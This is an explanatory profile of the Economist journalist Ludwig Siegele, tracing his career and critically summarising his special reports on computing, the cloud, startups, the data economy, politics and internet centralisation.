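# Ludwig Siegele: Career and Published Work at The Economist

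## Career and posts, from Die Zeit to The Economist

Ludwig Siegele is a German journalist who joined The Economist in 1998. He has covered the technology industry from San Francisco and London and reported on Germany from Berlin. In 2024 he became the paper's senior editor for AI initiatives.

Most of what he has written for The Economist is hard to identify because the magazine prints nearly all its articles without a byline. In One Man and His Blog's *The Economist in the age of AI* (2025), a speaker from the company says, "we've never had bylines on our print product". An unsigned 2009 article on the computer industry may well be Siegele's, but readers cannot tell from the page.

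Special reports are the main exception. Each is a set of linked articles on one subject, usually by one journalist, whom the paper names. The paper called them surveys until the later 2000s. *Book References*, the source list for the book *Living Networks*, credits three from 2000 and 2001 to Emma Duncan (electronic entertainment), Tom Standage (the mobile internet) and Robert Guest (technology and development). The writer's name can appear in the introductory line under the headline, which may be why the company can still say it has no bylines.

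The Economist has recently relaxed its anonymity on video. In October 2025 the company launched Insider, a twice-weekly video show built around its journalists' personalities. According to *How The Economist captures the young generation in the age of AI* (2026), the show features 10 to 15 people from a newsroom of 300. It does not identify who wrote the older articles.

### From Paris to California

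Siegele has a degree in economics and political science from Cologne University and two in journalism, from the Kölner Journalistenschule in Cologne and the Centre de Formation des Journalistes in Paris. The World Economic Forum's undated profile, *Ludwig Siegele*, gives the fullest account of his training and posts. He began in 1990 as Paris business correspondent for Die Zeit, a German weekly newspaper. Five years later he moved to California to write about the internet for several German publications.

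Three other profiles give much the same account and share some whole phrases: one on Edge, a website for essays on science and ideas; one from the Creative Bureaucracy festival; and Berlin Science Week's *Ludwig Siegele*, written for an event in 2024. Nothing in them conflicts, but they probably all go back to a biography he supplied, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

The Economist hired Siegele in 1998 as US technology correspondent. He held the post until 2003, through the last years of the dotcom boom, the crash and the long slump in technology spending that followed.

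### The 2003 survey of the IT industry

The Economist published *Paradise lost*, a survey of the information-technology (IT) industry under Siegele's byline, on May 8th 2003, the year he left for Berlin. *Paradise lost* argued that the downturn was more than the bottom of another cycle, because the industry was maturing, and that Silicon Valley had not yet accepted this (Siegele, 2003).

Siegele began with Moore's law, the forecast by Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. People usually give the interval as 18 months, but Moore first said one year and later two. Between 1971 and 2001 the number doubled every 1.96 years on average, roughly a 40,000-fold increase. During the boom the industry came to expect the same kind of growth from share prices, audiences and venture capital. Siegele did not think Moore's law had failed.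 He reported Moore's argument that Intel could keep up the pace for another decade, and asked whether customers would still care.

For the long view, Siegele drew on Carlota Perez, a researcher at the University of Sussex who studies technological revolutions. In her model, each revolution has two periods. During "installation", engineers and investors explore a new technology, early fortunes attract more capital, and a bubble forms. During "deployment", the leading firms grow bigger and slower, the technology becomes easier to use and more reliable, and it spreads throughout society. Perez was mainly concerned with the social and regulatory choices needed at the turning point between the two. Siegele argued that sellers and buyers of technology would also have to change their habits.

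Siegele used British railways as a precedent. After the railway mania collapsed in 1847, shares fell by 85% and hundreds of businesses failed, but traffic levelled off only briefly, then grew by 400% over the next two decades. A technology can flourish while most of the firms that sell it do badly. "I am optimistic about technology, but not about profits," the economist Brad DeLong told him.

#### Why hardware loses its value

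The mechanism behind the thesis was commoditisation. Engineers picture computing as a stack of layers, with hardware at the bottom, then the operating system, the database, the applications, and services at the top. A new product usually enters near the top, where it is scarce and earns good margins. As more people understand it and makers settle on standards, its price falls and it ends up competing mainly on cost.

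Siegele added a distinction from Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School. A technology is in "undershoot" while it is still too poor for most customers, who will pay a lot for a small improvement. Once it does more than most of them need, it is in "overshoot", and margins shrink. PCs had reached that stage, and servers, the machines that supply data to other computers, were following. Marc Andreessen, who then ran the software start-up Opsware, told him that a server running the Unix operating system cost $300,000, while ten Dell machines cost $30,000 in total and performed better.

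Siegele's main example was Google, which had built its data centres from ordinary parts, some held in place with Velcro straps, and ran them on free software. It packed 80 machines into a rack and had so far done without Itanium, Intel's most powerful processor. He reasoned that if a firm with such demanding work could manage without the best chips, then chips too were increasingly in overshoot, and the 30-year race to make them more powerful was ending. Another reason was that the cost of shrinking transistors was itself rising exponentially. Nick Tredennick, who edited a technology newsletter, expected buyers to settle for "value transistors", good enough for the job at the lowest price.

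Intel's president, Paul Otellini, disagreed, and Siegele printed his answer. Otellini said that whenever chips become good enough for one use, another appears that needs more power, and that Google would need bigger machines as soon as it offered video search. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he was closer to the truth about demand, which kept growing. But Google's way of getting computing power, from very many cheap machines working together, also became normal.

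#### Computing as a utility

If machines were becoming commodities, profit had to come from elsewhere. Siegele looked for it first in software that would make a network of machines behave like a single computer. He treated this as the industry's next platform (a shared base on which other firms build products) after mainframes, minicomputers and PCs.

The need for it came from complexity. Since the late 1980s separate departments had bought their own systems, and the internet had then forced companies to connect them. The figures in the survey suggest how badly this had gone:

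- Firms spent 70–90% of their IT budgets on keeping existing systems running.
- They bought almost $50 billion of servers a year, and often used less than 30% of the capacity.
- Managing a storage system cost five times as much as buying it. Less than 20 years earlier, management had come to only a third of the total cost.

The proposed solution was "virtualisation", in which software would pool processing power, storage and network capacity and allocate them to applications as needed, so that staff would step in only when something unusual happened. Google had written a program of this kind for itself, and by some estimates about 30 people looked after its 54,000 servers. Siegele concluded that once the technical problems were solved, computing would become a utility and software an online service.

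This is close to a description of cloud computing, the supply of computing power, storage and software over the internet from large data centres, on which he wrote a special report in 2008. He was less accurate about who would sell it. He followed the contest between HP, IBM, Microsoft, Sun and a group of start-ups, and doubted that customers would rely on newcomers alone. He noticed that the established firms wanted the new software to protect their existing businesses, which were hardware for HP and Sun, consulting for IBM and Windows for Microsoft. Amazon, later the largest seller of cloud computing, appears only as a customer that had cut almost $20m from its quarterly technology spending.

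The other potential source of profit was services, and a shorter piece in the survey described economic research at HP and IBM. Bernardo Huberman's five-person team at HP had devised a way to forecast uncertain events with a small group of people. The researchers measured each person's attitude to risk and skill at prediction, then used the results to weight and combine the forecasts. One HP division was already trying the method to forecast its revenue. The remaining chapters covered the power customers were gaining over suppliers through open standards and more careful spending, and the industry's closer relations with government.

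#### A reader's objection

Two days after the survey's date, the web engineer Mark Nottingham recommended it to anyone in the industry, though he said little of it was new. Nottingham (2003), in *IT Survey in the Economist*, liked the use of history to judge coming trends. He called it "questionable journalism" to illustrate the predicted rise of consulting and services with a chart sourced from IBM, a company that saw consulting opportunities everywhere, but he did not object to the prediction itself.

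The complaint applies to more than one chart. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who told Siegele that the industry had entered a "post-technological period", was an IBM manager, and Andreessen, who predicted that everything except applications and services would become a commodity, was selling software for data centres. Siegele sometimes warned the reader about such interests. When HP's chief technology officer claimed that only the biggest vendors could deliver the new systems, Siegele added that HP had a lot at stake in them. He also had evidence that did not depend on anyone's sales pitch, above all Google's data centres and the record of the railways. The case for cheap hardware is better supported than the forecast that services would be the industry's most profitable layer.

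### The book on SAP

Siegele also wrote a German-language book about business software with Joachim Zepelin, *Matrix der Welt – SAP und der neue globale Kapitalismus* ("Matrix of the World: SAP and the New Global Capitalism"). SAP, a German company founded by former IBM employees, makes software that large firms use for work such as accounting and purchasing.

E-3 Magazine's *The soul of a new machine* (2019) compares Siegele and Zepelin's book about SAP with Tracy Kidder's prize-winning account of engineers racing to build a computer at Data General. The magazine suggests that a similar book about SAP's founders would describe a struggle for consistency, transparency, standardisation and integration, and that Siegele and Zepelin "have almost succeeded" in writing it. E-3 serves people who work with SAP's products, and it opposed breaking up the company when the German press was speculating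 about a sale of parts of it. Its praise mostly shows that the book still had readers in the trade in 2019.

### Berlin, London and back

In 2003 The Economist moved Siegele to Berlin as Germany correspondent, his one long posting outside technology and business. He stayed until 2008. The paper's regular coverage of Germany had no bylines, so the profiles list the post but not which articles he wrote.

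He then moved to London to cover the IT industry, and in 2011 became online business and finance editor. Edge describes that job, his first at The Economist with responsibility for a digital product, as running part of the website. From 2014 to 2018 he was technology editor, still in London. While there he wrote his special reports of 2010 and 2014, and one on technology and politics in 2016.

From November 2018 to March 2019, Siegele was Mercator Technology Fellow in the policy-planning unit of the German Foreign Office in Berlin, according to the World Economic Forum and Creative Bureaucracy. Policy-planning units work on longer-term questions that a foreign ministry's regional desks have little time for. By then, he had covered both German politics and American technology companies as a journalist.

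In March 2019 he returned to San Francisco, this time as US technology editor, and the following year he published a special report on the data economy. The World Economic Forum still lists him as US technology editor, but he has changed jobs twice since then. In 2022 he returned to Berlin as European business editor, covering companies across the continent. According to his Berlin Science Week profile, he became senior editor for AI initiatives in 2024, working on The Economist's own use of AI. The profile dates from that year, so it does not show whether he still held the post in late 2026.

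## Special reports on the cloud, startups and the data economy

Four of Siegele's later special reports continue roughly from where the 2003 survey ended. *Let it rise* (2008) and *A Cambrian moment* (2014) cover what companies do once they can rent computing power cheaply instead of buying it. *It's a smart world* (2010) and *Mirror worlds* (2020) cover software copies of the physical world and the data that keep those copies up to date.

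### Cheap shared computing

#### The cloud in 2008

*Let it rise*, a 14-page report, came out in October 2008, as a recession approached. Siegele argued that computing was moving back into large data centres and that people would be able to use it from anywhere. The Technology Liberation Front (2008), a technology-policy blog, quoted his forecast that digital technology would "penetrate every nook and cranny of the economy and of society". He also foresaw "some tricky political problems".

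He reasoned partly that processors had become cheap and powerful and networks fast, so it mattered less where a machine stood. He also pointed to waste in data centres. According to the excerpts in *Where does all the computer power go* (2008), America had about 7,000 data centres, most of them one-off designs, which on average used only 6% of their servers' capacity. Nearly 30% of the servers sat idle, but nobody had removed them. Staff often found out what a machine was for by unplugging it and waiting for someone to complain.

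Virtual machines offered a solution. A virtual machine is software that behaves like a separate computer, so several can share one physical server. VMware's *The Economist does cloud computing* reproduces the report's explanation that operators can start virtual machines in minutes and move them while they run, for example to gather them on one server and save energy. Siegele had described this pooling in 2003, and companies were now selling it.

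His main example was a data centre that Microsoft was building in Northlake, near Chicago. *Where the Clouds Meet The Ground* (2008), the chapter on data centres, put the building's cost at $500m and its area at 500,000 square feet. Trucks delivered the servers in 40-foot shipping containers that held up to 2,500 each. Workers then connected electricity, the network and cooling water, and the machines were ready within four days. Microsoft could therefore add servers as demand grew and avoid paying for idle ones. The ground floor would take 200 containers, and the building would one day hold 400,000 servers. Siegele compared the data centre to Henry Ford's first large factory, at Highland Park in Michigan, and thought it might become the symbol of a new industrial era.

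Those numbers were planned figures. Gizmodo's *Microsoft’s 224,000 Servers Fit Into 112 Containers* later gave totals a little over half of what Siegele had reported. The building had grown, however, to more than 700,000 square feet, according to Microsoft, with 60 megawatts of power, half of it in the first phase.

Specialists liked the report but learned little from it. The blog post *The Economist on cloud computing* said it "contains nothing new to those in the know", though the blogger saved it for teaching. In *The Economist tours the cloud*, Nicholas Carr, who had published a book on the same subject that year, called it "a good primer". The complaint that it contained nothing new is fair, since Siegele had predicted much of it five years earlier. But he was writing for general readers, and the Technology Liberation Front recommended the report even to people who knew the subject well.

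The chapter on politics, "Computers without borders", has aged best. Officials in many countries had started taking an interest in the cloud, some because of jobs and others because of law enforcement. People in the industry feared that governments would make them build more data centres than they needed and obey many sets of rules. Some proposed free-trade zones for data centres, with common rules. An unsigned editorial in the same issue, *Computing's trade-off between sovereignty and efficiency* (2008), warned that providers might one day have to build data centres in every country where they did business.

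Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) reports more than 400 data centres in 70 regions. That figure bears out the forecast of computing on an industrial scale, but it is weaker evidence about regulation, because providers also have commercial reasons to build near their customers.

#### Startups in 2014

Russ Daniels, who worked on HP's cloud strategy, thought the cloud's biggest promise was to make computing cheap and easy enough to reach new markets, according to Microsoft's *Economist Cumulus*. Siegele's *A Cambrian moment*, published in January 2014, described how startups, one of those markets, had used the cloud.

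The title refers to the sudden multiplication of life forms about 540m years ago. On one explanation, the basic building blocks of life had just matured enough for complex organisms to assemble quickly. Siegele argued that digital services had reached the same point. Programmers could copy free code from the internet, and application programming interfaces (APIs) let one service use another for maps, payments or phone calls. They could then host the result on Amazon, distribute it through Apple's App Store and use Facebook to help market it. Startups were experiments built on these platforms, and most would fail. The crisis that began in 2008 had also pushed young people towards startups, by leading many to give up on finding a conventional job.

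From this he predicted that platforms with small, innovative firms working on top of them would become the prevailing model across the economy. He already saw it in banking, telecommunications, electricity and even government.

Siegele's best evidence in the chapter *Launching a startup has become fairly easy* (2014) was Naval Ravikant's account of founding two companies. Ravikant started Epinions, a website for consumer reviews, in 1999. He and his friends raised $8m in venture capital, bought computers from Sun, licensed a database from Oracle, hired eight programmers and kept the servers in their own office. The first version took nearly six months. For AngelList, a social network for startups and investors, he spent tens of thousands of dollars of his own money. He rented computing power and used mostly free software, and two developers finished in a few weeks.

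These figures imply that the cost fell by a factor of a hundred or more, and the labour from about four years of one programmer's time to a month or two. The comparison is rough, because the $8m is what Epinions raised, not necessarily what its first version cost, and the two sites did different things. Siegele's argument still holds with the more modest, tenfold fall that Ravikant himself gave for the industry. In Institutional Investor's *The Startup Funding Gold Rush*, he said that building and testing a technology-heavy product now cost a tenth of the $5m it might have cost ten years before.

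Startups had become cheap to launch, but the rest of the work was still hard. Founders now built a rough version of a product, measured how people used it, changed it and tried again, a method that Eric Ries had popularised as the "lean startup". Buffer, which schedules tweets, followed the method fairly strictly and had 1.2m users, of whom 13,000 (about 1%) paid. Tab, a payment service for London shops, closed in December 2013 after adding features that its users did not want. Scott Nolan, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested in the rocket company SpaceX, doubted that the method led to big inventions.

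Charles Day made a similar objection in *App-scale science* (Physics Today, 2014). He wrote that a startup that lightly combines existing ingredients is unlikely to upend a whole sector as Amazon did bookselling. His example was an app he had bought to record phone calls, which was "convenient, but not transformative". He is probably right about most apps, but Uber fits his argument less well. Day describes it as a combination of cars, smartphones and Google's maps, and it later upended the taxi business roughly as much as Amazon had bookselling.

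Siegele warned that startups might destroy more jobs than they created, at least in the shorter term. The founders' position was also less grand than it looked. He quoted the consultant Venkatesh Rao, who thought that investors were coming to resemble managers and entrepreneurs to resemble workers, now that accelerators (schools for startups) supplied office space and advice in return for shares. Y Combinator, the most prolific accelerator, took a 7% stake.

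The forecast about platforms looks half right. Microsoft's AI data centres cost tens of billions of dollars, so very few companies can build that layer and nearly everyone else has to rent it. But Microsoft's spending is not evidence of whether the firms on top will stay small.

### The mirror world

#### Smart systems in 2010

The idea behind *It's a smart world* (Siegele, 2010) comes from David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale. In *Mirror worlds?*, a chapter of his book from the early 1990s, he defines mirror worlds as "software models of some chunk of reality", fed enough information to follow every change in it. In Siegele's household example, when someone opens a door, its virtual copy opens too, and if the room gets cold, the software turns on the heating.

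Siegele argued that Gelernter had been "surprisingly prescient". Sensors, cameras and wireless networks were spreading, and people were adding their own data, mostly through smartphones. Siemens already kept virtual replicas of factories to monitor and rearrange them. Farmers could use sensors to track a cow from birth to slaughter. In cities, the ambition was to connect all such systems. URENIO, a research website, repeated the report's argument that a city becomes truly smart only when these systems are connected.

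The argument for these systems was efficiency. Utilities around the world lost 25–50% of their treated water to leaks. Traffic jams had wasted 4.2 billion working hours in America in 2007. A 5% improvement in the country's power grid would cut greenhouse emissions by as much as 53m cars produce. As in 2003, Siegele took some of his best figures from vendors. The power-grid estimate came from IBM, which was selling such systems under the slogan "Smarter Planet".

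He listed three fears: loss of privacy, including abuse by governments; malfunctions and attacks by hackers; and an unfair advantage for people with access to the systems. *Ever-Smarter Systems* (2010), a letter to The Economist, argued that he and the paper's editorial had missed the real dark side, that such technology preserves the status quo. It suggested that smart systems would have made the Roman empire better run but left its society much as it was.

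The Roman example assumes its own conclusion, but the point against the efficiency case is good, because a water company can stop its leaks without changing who owns the water. The letter also misreports Siegele slightly by mentioning hackers, autocrats and privacy but leaving out unequal access to information, the fear closest to its own complaint. Siegele gave that fear two sentences in his opening article, and ten years later he devoted a chapter to inequality.

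#### The data economy in 2020

*Mirror worlds*, published in The Economist's issue of February 22nd 2020, again centred on Gelernter's idea. The term "smart systems" had given way to "digital twins", digital copies of physical things that sensors keep up to date. These copies could also do more, because a twin stores the original's history and sometimes the physical laws that govern it, so its owner can simulate what the original might do next. Siegele suggested that coaches would be able to predict when an athlete might get injured and adjust the training.

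Siegele's chapter on infrastructure, *Should data be crunched at the centre or at the edge?* (The Economist, 2020), uses traffic lights in Las Vegas as its example. The startup SWIM.AI built digital twins of thousands of intersections there. Each twin takes in data on every car, every change of light and every pedestrian who presses the button, and continually predicts what the lights will do two minutes ahead. Ride-hailing firms such as Uber can use the predictions to choose routes.

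In 2010 Siegele had asked whether people wanted such a world, but in 2020 he more or less took it for granted and asked what kind of economy, markets, institutions and infrastructure would develop around it.

Artificial intelligence, barely mentioned in the 2010 introduction, was now one of the main uses for the data. The Economist's *Are data more like oil or sunlight?* explains that workers first clean and tag the data, for example by marking which shapes in a video are pedestrians. Scale AI, a startup in San Francisco, employed 30,000 taggers. Algorithms then learn from the tagged examples to recognise faces, steer cars or predict when a jet engine needs a check. Combining datasets often helps, as when engineers add weather records to an engine's usage data to forecast wear. Companies were also pooling their own data for AI, but Siegele warned that this achieved little where employees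 lacked the skills, distrusted the data or refused to share them.

#### Property or public good

The same chapter explains why nobody could agree on who should own data. Data are "non-rivalrous", meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and "excludable", because encryption can keep people out. So a society can treat them as private property, like oil, or as a public good, like sunlight. A "club good", which members share and manage together, falls between the two.

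Each has its difficulties. Advertisers and data brokers traded personal data, but most data were never traded. Company data sets differ too much for buyers and sellers to settle on a price, and a set that is worthless to one firm may be valuable to another. Personal data often concern more than one person, and Siegele asked who owns the fact that a dating site has matched a couple. Privacy law hindered open data, as did companies' reluctance to give away data that had cost them money. The clubs, such as MIDATA, a Swiss health-data co-operative, were mostly small and relied on public funds.

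America treated data like oil, China treated it like a public good under state control, and many European regulators treated it like infrastructure. Siegele expected none of these three approaches to win everywhere.

#### What the data are worth

Siegele estimated the value of America's data at $1.4trn–2trn, nearly 5% of the country's private physical capital, although the economist Diane Coyle told him, "There is no true value of data." He started with Statistics Canada's estimate that Canada's data, with related databases and research, were worth C$157bn–218bn ($118bn–164bn), and multiplied it by 12 because America's GDP was 12 times Canada's. He called the accuracy of the Canadian figure "a big 'if'", but did not question scaling it by GDP.

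The Canadian figure measures what data cost to produce. Statistics Canada's *The value of data in Canada* started from the wages of workers in selected occupations and assumed what share of their time went into data, such as 10–20% for financial analysts, though the agency called these shares "subjective assumptions". It added a margin for other costs, then accumulated the spending over the years, assuming that data stay useful for 25 years. Statistics Canada (2019) said it would keep the results out of the official national accounts until it had refined and validated them.

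Amegble, Bugge and Sinclair (2023), in *Estimation of Investment in and Stock of Data and Databases*, chose occupations and time shares more carefully, removed data that firms use for less than a year, and cut the useful life from 25 years to six. These changes lowered the estimated stock for 2018 by 70–75%. The revision covers data and databases but not data science, so it should be compared with only those two parts of the old total. The table applies Siegele's multiplier and exchange rate to both estimates.

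| Estimate for 2018 | Canada | America, at 12 times |
|---|---|---|
| Total that Siegele used | C$157bn–218bn | $1.4trn–2trn |
| Data and databases, old method | C$124bn–178bn | $1.1trn–1.6trn |
| Data and databases, new method | C$31bn–52bn | $280bn–470bn |

Multiplying by GDP adds another error, probably in the opposite direction, because it assumes that both economies use data equally heavily. Statistics Canada (2025) found that intangible assets, which include data and software, added 0.55 percentage points less to labour-productivity growth in Canada than in America between 2000 and 2019.

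Santiago Calderón and Rassier (2023), in *Valuing the US Data Economy Using Machine Learning and Online Job Postings*, directly estimated American business investment in data at $186bn in 2021 and $2.6trn for 2002–21 as a whole. The larger figure does not by itself support Siegele, because it adds up 20 years of spending without subtracting anything for data that have gone stale. If data lose 27.5% of their value a year, the rate that Amegble and colleagues used, investment at the 2021 level and growing at its average pace would sustain a stock of roughly $600bn.

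So the number was probably much too high. The claim that data are a form of capital has held up better. The 2025 revision of the international standard for national accounts recommends treating data as an asset when organisations produce them for their own use. *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.*, a study from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, finds that doing so for 2002–24 raises the measured contribution of information technology to American growth.

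To show how fast the data economy was growing, Siegele cited a forecast by the research firm IDC that the world would generate about 90 zettabytes of data in 2020 and 2021, more than in all the years before. The blog post *Ludwig Siegele On Data* (2020) called the report an "excellent overview" but objected that he did not clearly distinguish generating data from storing them. The world makes far too little storage to hold 90 zettabytes. If the extra data were valuable, the post argued, customers would pay to keep them and manufacturers would build more storage, so the average byte must be worth very little.

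#### Central or local, global or national

That objection also supports another part of the report. If most data are not worth keeping, it makes sense to sift them near the sensor and send on only what matters. Engineers call this edge computing, and Siegele saw it as a growing counter-movement to large data centres, which used a lot of energy and put privacy at risk.

However, there were strong reasons to process data centrally. García Veiga (2020), in *Infrastructure. Should data be crunched at the centre or at the edge?*, summarises the chapter's account of "data gravity": once a company keeps important data in one cloud, its applications follow, and it has to pay to move the data out. Amazon offered at least 14 ways to bring data in, including trucks that could carry 100 petabytes. It had 47.8% of the market in 2018, against 15.5% for Microsoft. AI also favoured centralisation. According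 to OpenAI, the computing power behind leading AI projects had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, compared with about every two years before that.

Siegele left open how far the counter-movement would go. Centralised computing has kept growing for AI. Microsoft's 2025 data centres hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the company is linking the sites into a single network.

He was more definite about borders, and later events have favoured his view. Internet companies had assumed that data would flow to wherever processing was cheapest, while governments increasingly demanded that data stay in their own countries. The Economist's *Governments are erecting borders for data* (2020) opens in a room at Microsoft's headquarters where staff discuss how to reshape the cloud as laws change. The worry of 2008 had become part of daily business. The demand has since widened from where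 data are stored to who owns the machines. Signal49's *The Digital Dividend*, a recent Canadian study, urges the country to treat data sovereignty as a "national imperative" and to own its cloud infrastructure.

#### Who gets the money

The last chapter, The Economist's *Who will benefit most from the data economy?*, is about how the gains are distributed. A few internet firms already took most of the profit. America and China accounted for 90% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, while Africa and Latin America accounted for 1%. But Siegele thought the split between capital and labour might prove the more pressing problem.

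Here he shifted his emphasis from 2014, when the main risk had been that technology would destroy jobs. Earlier upheavals had created new jobs, so he now saw the main risk as low pay in the new ones. People would increasingly do "data work", such as labelling pictures or correcting a system's answers, to train and improve AI. He reported the suggestion that AI should be called "collective intelligence", because so much of it comes from people. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft, expected this work to stay underpaid. A platform with few rivals can hold wages down, and it need not pay much for one person's data if it can infer the same information from someone else's.

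Siegele doubted that individual property rights would help. Hardly anyone reads a privacy policy, let alone shops around for the best price, and people who sell their genetic data also give away much of their relatives'. He was also sceptical of a "digital dividend" that California's governor wanted to fund from a levy on technology firms, because later politicians could cut it. He wrote more about Weyl's proposal for data co-operatives, which would bargain over pay as trade unions do. Weyl's argument about inference explains why he wanted everyone to join. A platform that can work out one person's data from another's can also work out members' data from data about non-members.

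## Special reports on politics and the centralised internet

Before writing in 2020 about who would profit from data, Siegele wrote two special reports on who gains power from digital technology. The first, published in March 2016 during the American primaries, covered politics. The second, published in June 2018, covered the internet, which a few large firms had come to dominate.

### Data and democracy in 2016

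Siegele (2016), in *The signal and the noise*, argued that the internet and large stores of data were changing the relationship between citizens and the people who govern them. He used two Republican candidates as examples. Donald Trump had more than 7m followers on Twitter, and the mainstream media often quoted his tweets. Ted Cruz's campaign relied on data, using algorithms to sort voters into types such as "stoic traditionalists". It also sent people who had skipped past elections official-looking letters, headed "Voting Violation", that compared their voting records with their neighbours'.

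Siegele expected data to matter more in the longer term than campaigning and organising online. Trump's victory over Cruz for the nomination counted against this view, but one contest is weak evidence either way. The protest movements supported it better. Social media had helped crowds gather quickly in Cairo, Istanbul and Hong Kong, but in Egypt the coalition that toppled Hosni Mubarak then broke up and the old powers returned. Governments that had been blind to the early internet now had "both a telescope and a microscope", and could search the digital trail protesters had left for the most influential activists.

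Siegele described the erratic course of such movements as "chaotic pluralism", a term from the book *Political Turbulence*. In the usual theory of pluralism, diverse but stable groups compete for influence. Mobilisations now spring from the bottom up, often in reaction to events, and can grow explosively and seemingly at random, according to a passage of his report reproduced in *A new kind of weather* by Margetts (2016), who co-wrote the book. Margetts and her co-authors treated each tiny political act on social media as a particle in a physical system. They thought that people might one day predict and trigger surges, much as meteorologists forecast the weather. In an extract in P2P Foundation's *Chaotic Pluralism*, they call for new democratic institutions to cope with this instability.

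Forecasting a surge would require a lot of data, so it matters who holds them. "Data are mainly helping those who already have information power," Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford University told Siegele.

#### The case for transparency

The closing chapter, *The data republic* (2016), says that rich parties could use their databases to target voters, and also to discipline rebellious candidates by cutting off their access. Data could make cities more efficient but also more controlling. Siegele proposed making the political use of data as transparent as possible. Zeynep Tufekci of the University of North Carolina wanted campaigns to publish every message they sent to voters, just as American campaigns have to disclose their spending. Eitan Hersh of Yale wanted voters to be able to check what campaign databases held about them.

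Tufekci's proposal seems more useful, because rivals cannot rebut an advert that only its targets see. Algorithms are harder to open up because, as Siegele pointed out, people who know how one works can game it, and some are too complex even for their authors to understand. He also hoped that voter files might one day be stored in a blockchain, a shared database that its users maintain together, so that citizens could reveal their data only to candidates they liked. But he thought it foolish to base policy on the hope that a new technology would turn up.

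The chapter opens with a line from Melvin Kranzberg, "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral", and describes him as an influential historian "of machinery". A historian of technology, writing in History News Network's *Technology and Politics* (2016), was thrilled by the quotation but "slightly irritated" by the description, comparing it to describing an Economist correspondent as someone who writes for a living. Kranzberg had helped found the Society for the History of Technology and was interested in much more than machines. The historian otherwise largely agreed with the report and added older examples of the pattern it described, such as the fax machines of Tiananmen Square in 1989. When Siegele quoted the line again two years later, he called Kranzberg a historian of technology.

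The chapter's ending creates a bigger problem, which the historian did not raise. It suggests that technology is "morally neutral" and that everything depends on how people use it, which is close to the view Kranzberg rejected. Stressing "morally" only partly resolves the conflict, because Siegele himself presented evidence that data tend to help people who already have power, and a tool that usually favours one side is not neutral.

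### How the internet became centralised

*How to fix what has gone wrong with the internet* appeared on June 30th 2018, a few months before Siegele's fellowship at the German Foreign Office. It covered the centralisation of online activity, data and control in a few firms or governments.

The internet's engineers had wanted a decentralised network that would keep working even if its central links failed, for example in a nuclear attack. Siegele explained that they made it "permissionless", meaning that any computer could join if it followed the protocols, the technical rules for exchanging data. The network also passed data along regardless of content. Tim Berners-Lee later designed the web in the same spirit. From the mid-1990s people set up millions of websites and tens of thousands of startups.

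Siegele thought that network effects, the usual explanation for the internet's centralisation, were an incomplete one. A service has network effects when it becomes more valuable to its users as more people join. Hal Varian, one of the two economists who had popularised the term, told him that it applied well to Facebook but much less to Google or Amazon.

The Economist's *More knock-on than network* (2018) starts from a gap in the internet's original design. Its protocols moved data and published pages, but kept no record of what a user had done before. Online shops need that record, so the browser company Netscape invented cookies, small files that let a website recognise a returning visitor. Cookies grew into digital identifiers, and companies stored the accompanying data on their own servers. Google kept people's searches, Facebook their identities and relationships, and Amazon their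 card numbers and purchases. The bodies that wrote the protocols might have filled the gap, but they were slow, and many of the internet's creators believed that open protocols would be enough to prevent centralisation.

Size began to bring further growth only after that. Google attracted users with a better service, the users attracted websites, and the users' searches supplied data for improving the results. Economies of scale also helped, since few rivals could afford millions of servers or private undersea cables. Advertising helped too, because it rewards firms for tracking people closely. Google and Facebook together took nearly 60% of what American advertisers spent online.

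The resulting network was much more centralised in some layers than in others. No company controlled the basic protocols, but two firms supplied nearly all smartphone operating systems and three dominated cloud computing.

#### What it cost

Siegele thought the giants invented a good deal themselves but discouraged invention elsewhere. Venture capitalists spoke of "kill zones", areas where they would not invest because a large firm might crush a startup or buy it cheaply. In 2014 he had described the big platforms mainly as a base for startups to build on, but he now also saw them as a threat to those startups.

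Siegele worried more about the political effects of centralisation. Facebook's clumsy policing of its network limited free speech, while trolls spreading misinformation had to get around only a few algorithms. Data held in one place were easier to steal or spy on. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on 87m Facebook users in underhand ways, and the documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 had shown that intelligence services needed to tap only a couple of cloud services. Governments also got large firms to block content for them.

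### Jeffersonians and Hamiltonians

Siegele organised the responses using a distinction from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale's article *Tech Platforms and the Knowledge Problem*, published in American Affairs. Jeffersonians, named after Thomas Jefferson, who distrusted concentrated power, want to break up giant firms or stop them buying others. Hamiltonians, named after Alexander Hamilton, who favoured strong central institutions, regard large firms as inevitable or even desirable and want the state to regulate them well. Pasquale's Hamiltonians range from Peter Thiel, an investor who praises monopoly as the reward for innovation, to Evgeny Morozov, a left-wing critic of the technology industry.

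If Google buys the traffic app Waze, a Hamiltonian may accept the deal because the driving data could speed up the development of self-driving cars. A Jeffersonian objects that such concentration deters small firms from attempting breakthroughs. The two camps also disagree about privacy. Hamiltonians argue that personal data are safer inside one well-regulated firm than scattered among many, while Jeffersonians suspect that a firm that denies outsiders access to its data is hoarding what future startups will need.

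Siegele gave the Hamiltonians three practical arguments: free, easy services had brought far more people online, a few powerful firms could restrain cybercrime and hate speech, and without cloud computing "AI would be nowhere". The third is about computing power, and Microsoft's enormous AI data centres have since confirmed it. Pasquale's Hamiltonians add that AI also needs huge pools of data in one place.

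That second claim was disputed at the time. The Economist's *How regulators can prevent excessive concentration online* describes Facebook, Google and Microsoft as "data distilleries" that turn what they collect into AI services. The blogger Chris Aldrich's excerpts from the same chapter include the view that the services, rather than the data, are valuable, and that some firms are better at developing them. Maurice Stucke, of the University of Tennessee, answered that a large store of data can keep competitors out.

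AI could also make centralisation worse. Jonathan Taplin, a critic of the industry, feared another loop in which more data improve an AI service, which then collects even more. In the extreme case, one company would become a "master AI" that ruled the internet and many other industries. Siegele acknowledged that this might never happen, but his report presented AI both as the Hamiltonians' best reason for tolerating large firms and as a reason to fear them.

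#### The Chinese version

China had the most centralised internet. *The ultimate walled garden* (2018) calls it "a kind of Hamiltonian internet", in which the state set the aims and a few firms carried them out. Alibaba collected the data for smart cities, Baidu for self-driving vehicles and Tencent for medical imaging. The government wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030, and China's 770m internet users gave it more data than any other country had.

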